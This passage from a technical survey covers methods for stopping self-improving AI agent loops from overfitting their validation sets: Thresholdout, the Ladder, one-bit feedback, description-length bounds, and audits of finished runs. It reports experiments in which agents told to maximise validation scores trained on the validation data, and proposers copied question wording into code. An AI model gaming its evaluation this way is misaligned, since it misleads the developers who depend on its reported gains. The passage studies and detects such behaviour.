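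The next table shows an invented example with $T = 4$ points, $\sigma = 0.5$ points and a budget of 2. The first $\gamma$ is $+0.6$, so $\hat{T}$ is 4.6. After the third query, a new $\gamma$ of $-0.7$ lowers $\hat{T}$ to 3.3.

| Candidate | Training score | Holdout score | Gap | Noisy threshold | Answer | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 − 0.9 = 3.7 | 62.0 | 2 |
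| 2 | 66.5 | 61.4 | 5.1 | 4.6 + 1.3 = 5.9 | 66.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 71.0 | 61.9 | 9.1 | 4.6 − 0.4 = 4.2 | 61.9 + 0.3 = 62.2 | 1 |
| 4 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 0.8 | 3.3 + 0.2 = 3.5 | 63.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 6.0 | 3.3 + 1.1 = 4.4 | 62.0 − 0.6 = 61.4 | 0 |
| 6 | 64.0 | 63.1 | 0.9 | none | refused | 0 |

Thresholdout detects candidate 3's large overfit but misses candidate 2's smaller one. A greedy gate that used these answers would rank candidate 2 above candidate 4, although candidate 4 has the higher holdout score. The algorithm guarantees accuracy only to within a tolerance somewhat larger than $T$, so it cannot rank candidates whose scores are closer than that.

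### The random-label experiment

Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes drawn from a normal distribution and a yes/no label chosen by coin toss. No classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst built one in three steps:

1. Measure how strongly each attribute correlates with the label, on both sets.
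2. Keep an attribute if the two correlations have the same sign and both are at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of a chance correlation.
3. Take the $k$ attributes with the largest training correlations, add up their values (reversing the sign of those with negative correlations) and predict the label from the sign of the sum.

With $k = 500$, the classifier scored over 63% on both the training set and the ordinary holdout. A short calculation reproduces this figure. About 5% of the attributes, or 504, pass step 2 by chance. Their holdout correlations average about 0.015, so the sum of 500 attributes leans towards the right answer by about 7.6, with a standard deviation of 22.4. Its sign is therefore right 63% of the time. The classifier combines many small chance correlations, as in the earlier vote among random lists.

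With Thresholdout, using a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01, the analyst got a valid estimate of the classifier's accuracy and did not overfit the holdout. A typical attribute's training and holdout correlations differ by about 0.014, so Thresholdout would have returned the training value for most attributes. The choice of attributes then depended almost entirely on the training set, so the holdout could still reveal whether the final classifier had overfit that set.

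In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes carried a weak real signal, and a classifier using exactly those 20 would be about 61% accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout, so the method avoided overfitting without hiding all the useful signal. Dwork and colleagues add that cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the analyst would still have used the same data to select the attributes and score the classifier.

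The experiment used settings that the proof does not cover. With the same threshold and 10,000 queries, the theorem would require about 7 million holdout records for each unit of budget.

### Max-information

The transfer theorem above concerns averages. To cover other analyses, such as a significance test or the choice of a model, Dwork and colleagues introduced max-information. An output $Y$ has max-information of at most $m$ bits about a test set $S$ if learning the output never makes a test set more than $2^m$ times as likely:

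$$\Pr(S \mid Y) \le 2^m \Pr(S).$$

If a later test would fail with probability at most $p$ for any candidate fixed in advance, it fails with probability at most $2^m p$ for a candidate chosen using an $m$-bit output $Y$ from the test set. When several outputs come from the same test set, $m$ is their total number of bits. Short outputs also have low max-information, so a developer can account for them and differentially private outputs in one calculation.

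For example, adding Laplace noise of scale 2 points to one score on 1,000 items gives $\varepsilon = 0.05$. If the items are independent, the noisy score's max-information is at most 5.5 bits, except with probability 1%. A test with a 0.1% error rate for a fixed candidate then has an error rate of at most 5.6% after the proposer has seen that score. A developer can therefore run the exact test for wins and losses on reused items, but needs a much stricter significance level after releasing even one fairly noisy score.

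### Items needed for a guarantee

The theorem for Thresholdout has very large constants. To keep every answer within $\tau$ of the true score with probability $1-\beta$, it sets $T = 3\tau/4$ and $\sigma = \tau/(96\ln(4k/\beta))$ for $k$ queries. For budgets of ordinary size, the required number of holdout items is then

$$n \ge \frac{1536\,B\,\ln(4k/\beta)}{\tau^2}.$$

The next table compares how many items are needed for an error of at most 10 points with 95% confidence. The noise row uses the formula that Jung and colleagues derive for normally distributed noise.

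| Method | 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed in advance | 415 | 650 |
| Fresh items for every query | 41,000 | 6.4 million |
| Noise added to every score | 80,000 | 930,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 10 | 14 million | 21 million |

By this theorem, Thresholdout needs less data than using fresh items would only if there are at least 3,200 queries per unit of budget. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the values in the proof for direct use.

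Jung and colleagues considerably improved the constants for added noise, but adding noise still beats using fresh items only above about 310 queries and 146,000 items. The formula from Rogers and colleagues gave a lower break-even of 70 queries and 28,000 items in the earlier calculation, but the printed formula counts only half the noise's contribution. Counting all the noise their mechanism adds raises the break-even to about 190 queries and 85,000 items. At 99% confidence, the formula from Jung and colleagues is the better of the two.

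Assumptions about the data can also reduce the privacy loss. *Improved Generalization Guarantees in Restricted Data Models* (2022) shows that limited independence within the data can reduce the privacy loss from many analyses to that of one or two. This is unlikely to help most self-improvement loops, because they run every candidate on the same whole tasks.

### Guess and Check

In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, Thresholdout performed much better than its guarantee suggests. They set an error limit of 10 points and asked up to 40,000 queries. With more than 5,000 items, Thresholdout always answered every query within the limit, although its best proven bound gave no useful guarantee at these sizes.

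To turn such performance into a guarantee, Rogers and colleagues proposed Guess and Check:

1. Divide the data into a guess set and a holdout set.
2. Let any method, including Thresholdout, use the guess set to propose a score and a margin of error.
3. Calculate the holdout score and its own margin of error. Release the proposal if the two scores differ by no more than the proposed margin minus the holdout's margin.
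4. Otherwise release a rounded holdout score, and require stronger evidence in all later checks.

The guarantee holds even if the guessing method has no proof of its own. With about 2,000 items or more, Guess and Check needed less data than using fresh items for each query. With at least 8,000 items, it answered nearly 100 times as many queries when Thresholdout supplied the guesses as when the guesses came from adding normally distributed noise. In a run with 30,000 items, 4 of 40,000 checks failed, and the proven error bound was almost always within a factor of two of the actual error.

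These results depend on a fairly harmless sequence of queries. Only 199 of the 40,000 queries exploited earlier answers, and these became rarer as the run went on. The rest were random and fixed in advance. Rogers and colleagues also tuned each method's settings for this sequence. A proposer that adapts every candidate to earlier scores would probably fail more checks, and each failure makes later answers less precise. An error limit of 10 points is far too wide for a gate that must detect a gain of 2 points.

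### Thresholdout as an acceptance gate

A gate should query the paired difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's scores, not each score separately. With separate queries, Thresholdout might return the training score for one version and a noisy holdout score for the other, as it did for candidates 2 and 3 in the example. The difference on each item lies between $-1$ and 1, so replacing one item can change the average difference by up to $2/n$, compared with $1/n$ for a single score. The noise must therefore be twice as large to give the same privacy. Pairing reduces the sampling error but not this added noise, which must be scaled to the largest possible change.

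A system that edits prompts or code has no training score in the usual sense. The obvious substitute is the candidate's gain on practice items the proposer has read, but this can be far too high. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* describes greedy runs that used the same 20 examples to write and to accept changes. The average gain on those examples reached 24.44 points and diverged from the gain on 100 test examples. Gaps like this would quickly use up the budget.

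A better choice is the gain on the validation set, provided that the proposer cannot read its items. Dwork and colleagues note that any estimate may replace the training score, and that the algorithm can check for errors in one direction only. The validation set then takes the role of the training set, and the confirmation set that of the holdout:

1. Reject the candidate if its validation gain is too small. This does not touch the confirmation set.
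2. Otherwise subtract the confirmation gain from the validation gain.
3. If the result is at most $\hat{T} + \eta$, return the validation gain. If it is larger, return a noisy confirmation gain and reduce the budget by 1.
4. Accept the candidate if the returned gain exceeds a minimum that is larger than $T$.

The minimum must exceed $T$ because the returned validation gain may be too high by about that much. This makes $T$ hard to choose. Suppose there are 500 validation and 600 confirmation items, and the two versions differ on a fifth of them. Even for a candidate that does not overfit, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of 2.7 points. If we ignore the added noise, a threshold of 2 points would wrongly flag 23% of such candidates and soon exhaust the budget. A threshold of 8 points would flag almost none, but the gate would have to reject nearly every improvement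 to a mature agent.

Errors below the threshold can also add up. In Hu and Tang's greedy loops with 16 validation items, a threshold of 8 points would miss the average overstatement of later acceptances, yet the incumbent's inflation reached 13.6 points after 11 to 20 rounds. The developer should therefore also query the incumbent's gain over the original version occasionally.

Few loops have enough data for the formal guarantee. With 600 confirmation items and a budget of 4, a combined $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 requires noise with a scale of 27 points. Reducing the scale to 1 point requires 16,000 items. If several tasks come from one software project, the loop needs even more items, because the noise must hide the whole project.

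Many agent developers work with far smaller sets. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an agent optimizer whose largest test suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. Its other holdouts had four to eight cases, and suites of fewer than 20 cases had no holdout. On the largest suite, the score rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 on the held-out cases. The paper treats this as evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases. Even if the old and new versions differed on just those two, the new one would win both 25% of the time if they were equally good. Adding noise of scale 2 points would also give almost no privacy with 19 cases, since replacing one case could make an output 14 times as likely.

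Thresholdout stops answering when its budget runs out, and the developer can then end the search or supply a new confirmation set. Resetting the budget on the old set would void the guarantee. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to large test sets that take little compute to run, or to use without a guarantee as a warning that validation and confirmation results have diverged. Sun and colleagues considered sets of 2,000 and 10,000 items and chose to reveal only the acceptance decisions, leaving private summaries of the scores to future work.

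## Limiting what the test set reveals: the Ladder and description length

A developer can also limit overfitting by revealing less about the test set, because a proposer that receives only a few bits of information about the validation items can adapt to them in only a few ways. The Ladder limits this information during the search by releasing a new score only after a clear improvement. Description-length bounds apply the same reasoning after the search, to any final version that someone could describe briefly to an informed colleague.

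### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the public leaderboard of a competition. Let $\eta$ be a fixed step and $B_t$ the best score released after $t$ submissions, starting from $B_0 = 0$. For each candidate $c_t$, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Score the candidate on the validation set and keep the result hidden.
2. If $\hat{s}_D(c_t) > B_{t-1} + \eta$, round the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and release it as $B_t$.
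3. Otherwise release the old score again, so $B_t = B_{t-1}$.

Suppose the step is 4 points and the released best is 60%. A candidate that scores 63% and one that scores 40% both get the answer 60%. A candidate that scores 65% raises the released score to 64%.

The Ladder does not try to score every candidate accurately. It aims only for a small leaderboard error, which is

$$\max_{t}\,\Big|\max_{i \le t} s(c_i) - B_t\Big|.$$

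The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this the leaderboard principle, meaning that the test set has to track only the best model so far. The hardness results that set a limit of about $n^2$ queries apply when every query needs an accurate answer, so they do not rule out a small leaderboard error over many more submissions.

### Why few transcripts mean little overfitting

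The proof counts the possible transcripts, meaning the possible sequences of released scores:

1. Fix the proposer's random choices in advance. Each new candidate then depends only on the scores released so far.
2. The released score never falls, and each rise is at least $\eta$, so it can rise at most $1/\eta$ times. This leaves relatively few transcripts.
3. One could therefore list, before drawing the test set, every candidate that the proposer might submit under any transcript. The union bound for candidates fixed in advance applies to the whole list.

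With 10,000 test items and 1,000 candidates, exact scores allow about $10^{4000}$ transcripts, so the union bound limits the error only to 68 percentage points, which is useless. The Ladder with a step of 4 points allows only about $10^{50}$ transcripts. With 95% confidence, every candidate's measured score is then within 8 points of its true score, and the best released score is within 12 points of the best true score, because the step adds 4 points to the bound. Testing ten times as many candidates would raise the 12-point bound only to 13.5.

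A larger step leaves fewer transcripts but makes the released score coarser. With the best choice of $\eta$, the leaderboard error is at most on the order of

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $k$ candidates. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even if the contestant fixes all the candidates in advance.

### What the Ladder does not protect

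The guarantee covers the reported best score and does not ensure that each acceptance is correct. If a gate accepts a candidate whenever the Ladder releases a new score, a candidate in the example with 10,000 items could clear the 4-point step by luck and still leave the released score within its 12-point tolerance. The step also blocks real improvements smaller than 4 points, unless the search can keep building on versions that earned no new score. With 500 items and 1,000 candidates, the error rate above is about 30 points, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is too loose to help a developer whose agent improves by a point or two at a time.

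Choosing $\eta$ in advance is hard, so Blum and Hardt also give a parameter-free version. It stores the marks of the best version on every item. If $\sigma_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-item difference between the new version and the best one, the step is

$$\frac{\sigma_d}{\sqrt{n}},$$

or one standard error of the paired difference. If two versions differ on a fifth of 500 items, the step is 2 points. An equally good candidate, fixed in advance, would clear such a step about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt describe the test as primarily heuristic, since it ignores both adaptive reuse and multiple comparisons.

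They replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, which had 200 teams and a public score based on 3,600 items. The parameter-free Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's exact scores, with a few neighbouring places swapped in the top ten. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay is evidence that the Ladder does little harm. The evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the simulated vote among random guesses, where the Ladder soon stops reporting new best scores.

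Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, shows how a contestant who already knows some of the answers can make every submission beat the last, by getting the known items wrong at first and correcting a few more each time. He proves that no method that releases nearly exact scores, as both versions of the Ladder do, can have a leaderboard error below the order of $n^{-1/3}$. His Shaky Ladder adds Laplace noise to the comparisons and the released scores, which lowers the error to about $n^{-0.4}$. For 10,000 items, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 2.5 points instead of 4.6. In simulations, noise with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ removed most of the advantage gained by taking a vote among random guesses. On 500 items, that standard deviation would be 13 points, which is far too much noise for a gate.

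Running several Ladders on the same items weakens the guarantee. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a contestant has $M$ accounts, the number of items needed for an error of $\epsilon$ rises to the order of $M/\epsilon^3$. A developer who runs ten agents in parallel, each with its own Ladder on the same validation set, has the same problem.

### How much each kind of feedback reveals

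The counting argument works for any kind of feedback. Wang and colleagues apply it to their coding-agent optimizer and show that, if the proposer receives at most $b$ bits over $T$ rounds, the selected version's score is too high on average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln(T+1)}{2n}}.$$

The second term covers the final choice among the versions from all rounds. The next table applies the formula to six rounds.

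| What the proposer learns each round | 50 tasks | 5,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 points | 1.4 points |
| Whether the score improved | 25 points | 2.5 points |
| The exact score | 51 points | 7.3 points |
| Which tasks it fixed or broke | no useful limit | no useful limit |

Adding tasks does not help in the last row, because a list of changed tasks gets longer as the test set grows. Wang and colleagues give their optimizer such lists and use 50 validation tasks, so their bound guarantees nothing about their runs. They acknowledge that the bound is informative only when the feedback is small relative to the number of tasks.

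The formula does not include the size of an edit, so a proposer that rewrites a thousand lines after seeing six yes-or-no answers has less opportunity to overfit than one that changes a single line after reading every failed item.

An experiment in *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) supports the ordering in the table. It used a loop that rewrites the program around a video-understanding model. When the proposer could not see the validation questions, the evolved programs scored an average of 2.0 points higher on the validation set than on held-out data. With two richer kinds of feedback that included the questions' text, the gaps were 2.9 and 3.2 points. Hand-written programs had no gap. The share of a validation advantage that carried over to held-out data fell from 54% to 30%. Proposers that saw the questions also repeated the questions' wording in the program's code more often than chance would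 explain.

### One-bit feedback

Bertran and colleagues reduced the Ladder's feedback to a single bit, which shows the proposer only whether a candidate beat the best so far. Their version reports no score and requires no minimum step, so it accepts the same candidates as a greedy gate with a stored score, but the proposer gets less information from the decisions.

Before the run, the developer fixes the maximum number of queries $T$, the maximum number of improvements $K$ and the error probability $\delta$. The starting version always counts as the first improvement. The transcript up to the $j$-th improvement is then fully described by which of the other $T-1$ queries were the remaining $j-1$ improvements, so the number of possibilities is at most

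$$N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured score of every version that set a record is within

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2KN_j/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. For 5,000 items, 50 queries, at most 7 improvements and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.4 points for the first version and 4.7 points for the seventh, which can arise in 14 million ways. With 500 items, the margins would be 7.5 and 15 points.

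In the earlier coin-tossing example, a proposer that learned only the gate's decisions ended with a score 12 points too high on 400 items, which is within the 23 points the bound allows. One-bit feedback therefore does not prevent overfitting on a small test set.

Bertran and colleagues tested the method with agents built on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The agents rewrote training scripts for eight tasks: predicting income from census records, classifying synthetic gene-expression data, judging the sentiment of film reviews, two image-classification benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet), image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The agents ran each task three times with numerical scores and three times with one-bit feedback. On all eight tasks, held-out results with one-bit feedback matched or slightly exceeded those with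 numerical scores.

Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were choosing among strategies that differed greatly, so knowing the direction of a change was enough. This is plausible because the agents started from simple scripts, but it may not hold for a mature system. A proposer that knows only that an edit failed cannot tell whether it fell slightly short or did much worse.

On the five classification tasks, a tighter formula for pass/fail marks gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and held-out scores actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. Because the margins hold for all record-setting versions at once, two versions whose intervals do not overlap really differ.

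Many accepted changes produce gains too small to pass that test individually, but a paired comparison can detect smaller gains. Each transcript determines both the new version and the one it replaced, so a developer can test their difference at a level of $\delta/(KN_j)$. If the two versions differ on a tenth of 5,000 items, this test requires a gain of about 1.6 points for the first accepted change and 2.7 points for the sixth. With 500 items, the required gains are about 5 and 9 points. The developer must keep the results of these tests from the proposer, because they would reveal more than the one bit that the calculation allows.

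### Describing a model to an informed colleague

A limit on feedback has to be in place before the search begins, but a description-length bound can be applied to existing models, even if nobody recorded how often researchers used the test set. Writing down every parameter of a neural network would take far too many bits for a useful bound, so Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, count the bits needed to tell an expert how to rebuild the model.

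Their imaginary expert knows everything that was known when the test set was created and nothing discovered since, like the character in the story who sleeps for twenty years. There are $2^k$ possible descriptions of $k$ bits, and the expert turns each one into a model without any information about the test items. The whole list of models is therefore fixed in advance, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the measured score of every model on it is within

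$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true score. Arora and Zhang use a sharper formula that gives narrower margins when the error rate is low.

The length of a description depends on what the expert already knows. Momentum, a standard aid in training, is older than the ImageNet test set, so a few words are enough to describe it. Batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network, came later and may have become popular because it improved ImageNet scores. The description must therefore spell out the formula for batch normalization, which takes about 100 bits. Arora and Zhang count ordinary English at either one bit per character or ten bits per word.

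They applied this to two well-known image classifiers, with 50,000 ImageNet pictures as the test set. The error rate is the share of pictures whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. The ranges reflect the two ways of counting English and whether the expert already knows the training methods of AlexNet, an earlier network whose design may not have depended on this test set.

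| Model | Description length | Measured error | True error at most (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 426 to 1,032 bits | 4.49% | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 362 to 980 bits | 5.29% | 8.08% to 10.35% |

These bounds rule out severe overfitting after years of reuse. They cannot confirm that ResNet-152 is the better model, because its 0.8-point lead is much smaller than the 3 to 5 points of error the bounds allow. The bounds also depend on someone's judgement about what the expert would know and could rebuild.

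### Reproducing a result from 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues replaced the imaginary expert with a real agent. A language-model agent can start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so it can try to rebuild a model without having seen the validation results. Their test has four steps:

1. An explorer agent improves a training script, guided by numerical validation scores.
2. A compressor agent reads the record of the search and describes the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
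3. A reproducer agent receives only this description, the training data and some starter code, and trains its own model.
4. The researchers compare the two models on the validation set. The reproduction succeeds if its result is no more than 5% worse than the explorer's, in relative terms.

With either 32 or 64 tokens, 38 of 41 record-setting versions passed, two failed on ImageNet and one failed on CIFAR-10. One language-modelling strategy had about 30 non-default settings, and its reproductions kept their performance down to 16 tokens. They became much worse at 8 tokens, when the description lost the batch size and other important choices. Reproducers that received an empty description did about as well as the explorer's first version, so the later improvements must have come from the descriptions.

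The formal guarantee for these short descriptions is weak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound for a 32-token description is about 20 percentage points on a test set of 5,000 items and 6 points on one of 50,000. The bound treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although nearly all of them are nonsense, and Bertran and colleagues leave a more precise count to future work. For now, the successful reproductions are better regarded as experimental evidence that the strategies are simple.

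### Failed reproduction as a warning

If a high score comes from details of the validation set, a fresh agent given a short description should fail to reproduce it. Bertran and colleagues tested this on the runs mentioned earlier, in which explorers could read the validation data and were told to maximise the validation score. For several tasks they also made overfitting easier, for example by cutting the CIFAR-10 validation set to 200 images and adding wrong labels. The explorers responded by training on the validation data.

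The reproducers received descriptions of up to 128 tokens. In the table, the overfitted versions are the 38 of 102 whose validation results were more than 10% better than their held-out results.

| | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitted versions | 38 | 0 |
| Other versions | 6 | 58 |

The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The reproducers had no validation data and were instructed to ignore any part of the description that mentioned it, so any advantage gained by training on that data was bound to disappear. The test is also too coarse for ordinary adaptive overfitting. For a model with 90% accuracy, the 5% tolerance is 4.5 percentage points, so the test would usually miss an inflation of 2 points.

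False alarms matter more when overfitting is rare. In the ordinary runs with numerical scores, where validation and held-out results stayed close throughout, a failed reproduction would have flagged 3 of 41 versions, all wrongly. A failed reproduction is therefore a reason to examine a version more closely, but not enough reason to reject it.

### Memorised benchmarks and long edits

All these bounds assume that information about the test set reaches the model only through the feedback or the description. A language model that saw the validation items during training has another source. Its training data also include which techniques later did well on public benchmarks, which Arora and Zhang's expert is assumed not to know. An agent given a short description containing "batch normalization" can implement it without being given the formula, so the token count leaves out some information that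 may have come from the test set.

Bertran and colleagues argue against serious contamination because the explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and because very short descriptions did not work. The agents therefore probably did not recall a complete solution, but partial memory could still have helped, and the researchers acknowledge that the question remains open.

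Many self-edits also do not fit into a short description. An agent may add hundreds of lines of tool code or a long file of lessons from past tasks. If 32 tokens cannot convey such a change, a failed reproduction may mean only that the change is complicated. A longer description does not help, because with 2,000 tokens and 5,000 items the formal bound exceeds 100 points. One-bit feedback suits such systems better because its guarantee does not depend on the length of the edit.

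The one-bit bound applies to the versions that the explorer itself produced. The description bound applies only to the reproduction, and the original could still be overfitted to the validation set. The description bound therefore covers the version in use only if the developer installs the reproduction. If the developer makes several reproductions from one description and keeps the one with the highest validation score, the bound must also count that choice, which adds three bits when there are eight reproductions.

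## Checking whether a finished run's gains are real

A developer has to build most of these remedies into a loop before it starts. Someone who receives only the log of a finished run can still find out how much of the gain is real by retesting the saved versions on items the loop never used. The shrinkage formula given earlier provides a first guess at the real gain, and the checks below measure it.

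### Count every attempt

The count of candidates should include every one the system tried, even those that failed, crashed or belonged to abandoned runs. By the earlier calculations, a greedy gate accepts about five of 200 equally good candidates if it compares them with the incumbent's stored score, and about 100 if it re-runs the incumbent each time. Many more acceptances than this suggest real improvements, unless each version inherits luck from the last one.

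The size of the total gain is often more informative. Gao and colleagues describe a run of 75 experiments on the *autoresearch* task that accepted eight changes, one of which only fixed the baseline. The other seven together lowered the validation measure by 0.020 bits per byte, about 20 times the noise in one score, so lucky seeds cannot explain most of the improvement.

### Compare the original and final versions

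The check is to run both the original and the modified version on the audit items under the same conditions, with new random seeds. The original needs a new run because its logged score may come from a different machine or an older language model. If the audit gain is close to the validation gain, most of the improvement is real. If it is much smaller, the loop has probably overfitted.

A small audit often cannot show whether a gain is real. Hu and Tang found that scoring both versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points. If the versions differ on a fifth of the items, reducing the standard error to 1.5 points takes about 900 items.

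The audit procedure can also be faulty. *Phantom Gains* (2026) recommends a no-op control, in which an unchanged system is audited as if it had been improved. Any gain in the control comes from noise or a mistake in the procedure. The paper also recommends calculating the audit's power in advance and training with at least three seeds, because in one of its experiments the third seed changed the finding.

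Even with three seeds, a 95% interval based on the $t$ distribution extends 4.3 standard errors each way, compared with 1.96 when the noise level is known. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a research loop on robot navigation. Nine lines of research beat their baselines by the loop's own convention, but only five did under a $t$ criterion.

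A successful audit shows that this run's final version is better than the original, but not that the loop would succeed again. Showing that requires repeating the whole run from the same start. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 studies of systems described as recursively self-improving. Of these, 60% tested on tasks that weren't used for selection, but only 22% audited two or more repeats of the full loop.

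### Plot both scores by round

To check the gains, an evaluator can score the original, the final version and several accepted versions in between on the audit items, and plot these scores beside the validation scores. The evaluator should subtract any gap that already existed at the start, because one set may be easier.

| Validation score | Audit score | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises about as much | Most of the gain is real |
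| Rises | Rises, then levels off | Later acceptances were mostly luck |
| Rises | Falls | The gate accepted harmful changes |
| Levels off | Levels off | Real gains have run out, or a lucky stored score blocks them |

Installing the version with the highest audit score turns the audit set into a validation set and brings back the winner's curse, so the chosen version's score tends to overstate its true performance. Similar versions tested on the same items also have correlated chance errors, so a run of high scores that is due to luck can look like a steady trend.

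### Remove changes and roll back

A removal test takes one accepted change out of the final version and measures the effect on the score. An add-one test adds that change alone to the original version. The two tests can give different results when changes interact. For example, if two changes fix the same fault, removing either one has no effect, but removing both brings the fault back. Removal tests should therefore also take out changes in groups.

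*Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports tests in which changes to robot-navigation agents were each added alone. For one agent, two automatic optimizers each found an improved version, with held-out gains of 5.6 and 6.6 points. In each version, a single change to how the agent processed its observations gave almost the whole gain (5.7 and 5.2 points). The other changes contributed between −3.6 and +0.3 points.

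Removing harmful changes can improve the result further. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes coding agents that tried to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. A thorough round of removals cut the best result by about 20 steps, to 2,930. The agent also readjusted some settings in that round, which may account for part of the gain. The agents rarely removed anything without being told to.

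Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a later study of 18 models, found that the strongest models repeated the removal tests after every merge. One model deleted two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new change had made them useless. Another found pairs of changes that helped together but did harm separately, so testing each change alone would have missed them.

Noise makes removal tests unreliable for small effects. If 20 accepted changes have no effect, about ten will look harmful, and removing those ten will appear to raise the score. The final check of the pruned version therefore needs items that were not used to choose which changes to remove.

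An automatic pruning rule can fail to remove useless components. *RRSI* (2026) marks a component for removal if none of its recently tested edits produced a positive measured gain. If a useless component has had three edits, each independently as likely to raise the score as to lower it, the rule will fail to mark it seven times out of eight.

A change with no measurable benefit may still help slightly, but rolling it back is usually sensible because extra code and instructions use computing time and make later faults harder to find. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), an agent withdrew edits after reserved tasks failed to confirm their gains. Those edits had raised its score on the tasks used to develop them, but never by more than two standard errors. The one edit it kept had performed clearly better in five tests before the agent asked for confirmation.

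### Test on other tasks or a larger model

An audit set drawn from the same source as the validation set can't show whether a change works elsewhere. A gain that also appears on a different benchmark or a larger model is much less likely to depend on particular validation items. If the gain doesn't carry over, the change may still be useful for the original tasks.

A fair transfer test also needs a matched search that starts from the original program. In *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), agents took programs found under one objective and improved them further under another, but there was only one search per new objective and no matched search for comparison. The results therefore do not show that the earlier discoveries helped, or how often such transfer succeeds.

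### AutoLR: 1,586 evaluations and a moving baseline

NetEase, a Chinese technology company, uses a system called AutoLR to improve the recommendations in DASHEN, its app for gaming communities. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, examined several months of its logs. Language-model agents propose changes to the recommendation model and write the code. A fixed program then trains the changed model, combines measures of clicks and viewing time into one score, and makes one of three decisions:

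- KEEP, for a gain above a threshold, makes the changed code the baseline for later experiments.
- PACK, for a smaller but promising gain, saves the candidate and leaves the baseline alone.
- DISCARD rejects candidates with too little gain or too much harm to a protected metric.

Removing duplicates, unfinished runs and baseline runs from the 4,250 log entries left 1,586 completed evaluations. Based on the reported percentages, about 70 of these led to a KEEP.

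A KEEP needed only one run. The program could have raised its threshold in line with the measured run-to-run noise, but the noise measurement was switched off and no usable earlier one remained, so the program used a fixed threshold. Since the logs record the threshold for only 480 evaluations, Zhang, Chen and Xiao applied a common value of 0.001 to all of them:

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
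|---|---|---|
| Evaluations with a measured change | 810 | 773 |
| Width of the middle half of measured changes | 0.00126 | 0.00120 |
| Share above 0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Share of completed evaluations kept | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The width of the middle half of the measured changes reflects both real differences and noise, so we can't tell from it how many gains were luck. If the measured changes were normally distributed, noise accounted for half their variance, and the baseline's score was accurate, a change with no effect would have a measured gain above 0.001 about 6% of the time, roughly as often as the actual candidates did. With much less noise, nearly all the kept changes could be real improvements.

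*AutoLR* identifies a "KEEP ratchet", in which a lucky measurement becomes the reference for later experiments and the code behind it becomes their starting point. Since only gains above the threshold move the baseline, the record rises steadily whether or not the model improves. The logs establish that this could happen, but they contain too few repeated runs of fixed versions to estimate the rate of false promotions or to show that a particular rising curve failed to reproduce. Running the first and last baselines several times on new data would provide the missing evidence.

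Separate evidence indicates that the system found some useful changes. Engineers chose candidates to test with real users, and nine launches followed. Eight of them raised total viewing time by 1.0% to 1.7%. The launch records do not include confidence intervals or the number of candidates that failed these tests. The launches also cannot be traced to particular offline results, so they do not validate the rising score.

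Zhang, Chen and Xiao propose stricter conditions for changing the baseline, which they have not tested:

1. The gain must be large enough to matter in practice.
2. No protected metric may fall by more than its permitted amount.
3. A repeat run under the same conditions must confirm the gain.
4. Without a matching noise measurement, the program must not promote the candidate, but may save it for later.

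To avoid the lock-in described earlier, the developer should also store the score from the confirmation run, not the first run, as the new baseline.

### What carried over from autoresearch

Karpathy's two-day *autoresearch* run tested its changes on a 12-layer model. The 11% cut in training time mentioned earlier came from applying the roughly 20 kept changes together to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which records how quickly people can train a model that outperforms GPT-2, lists the training time as 2.02 hours before the changes and 1.80 hours after.

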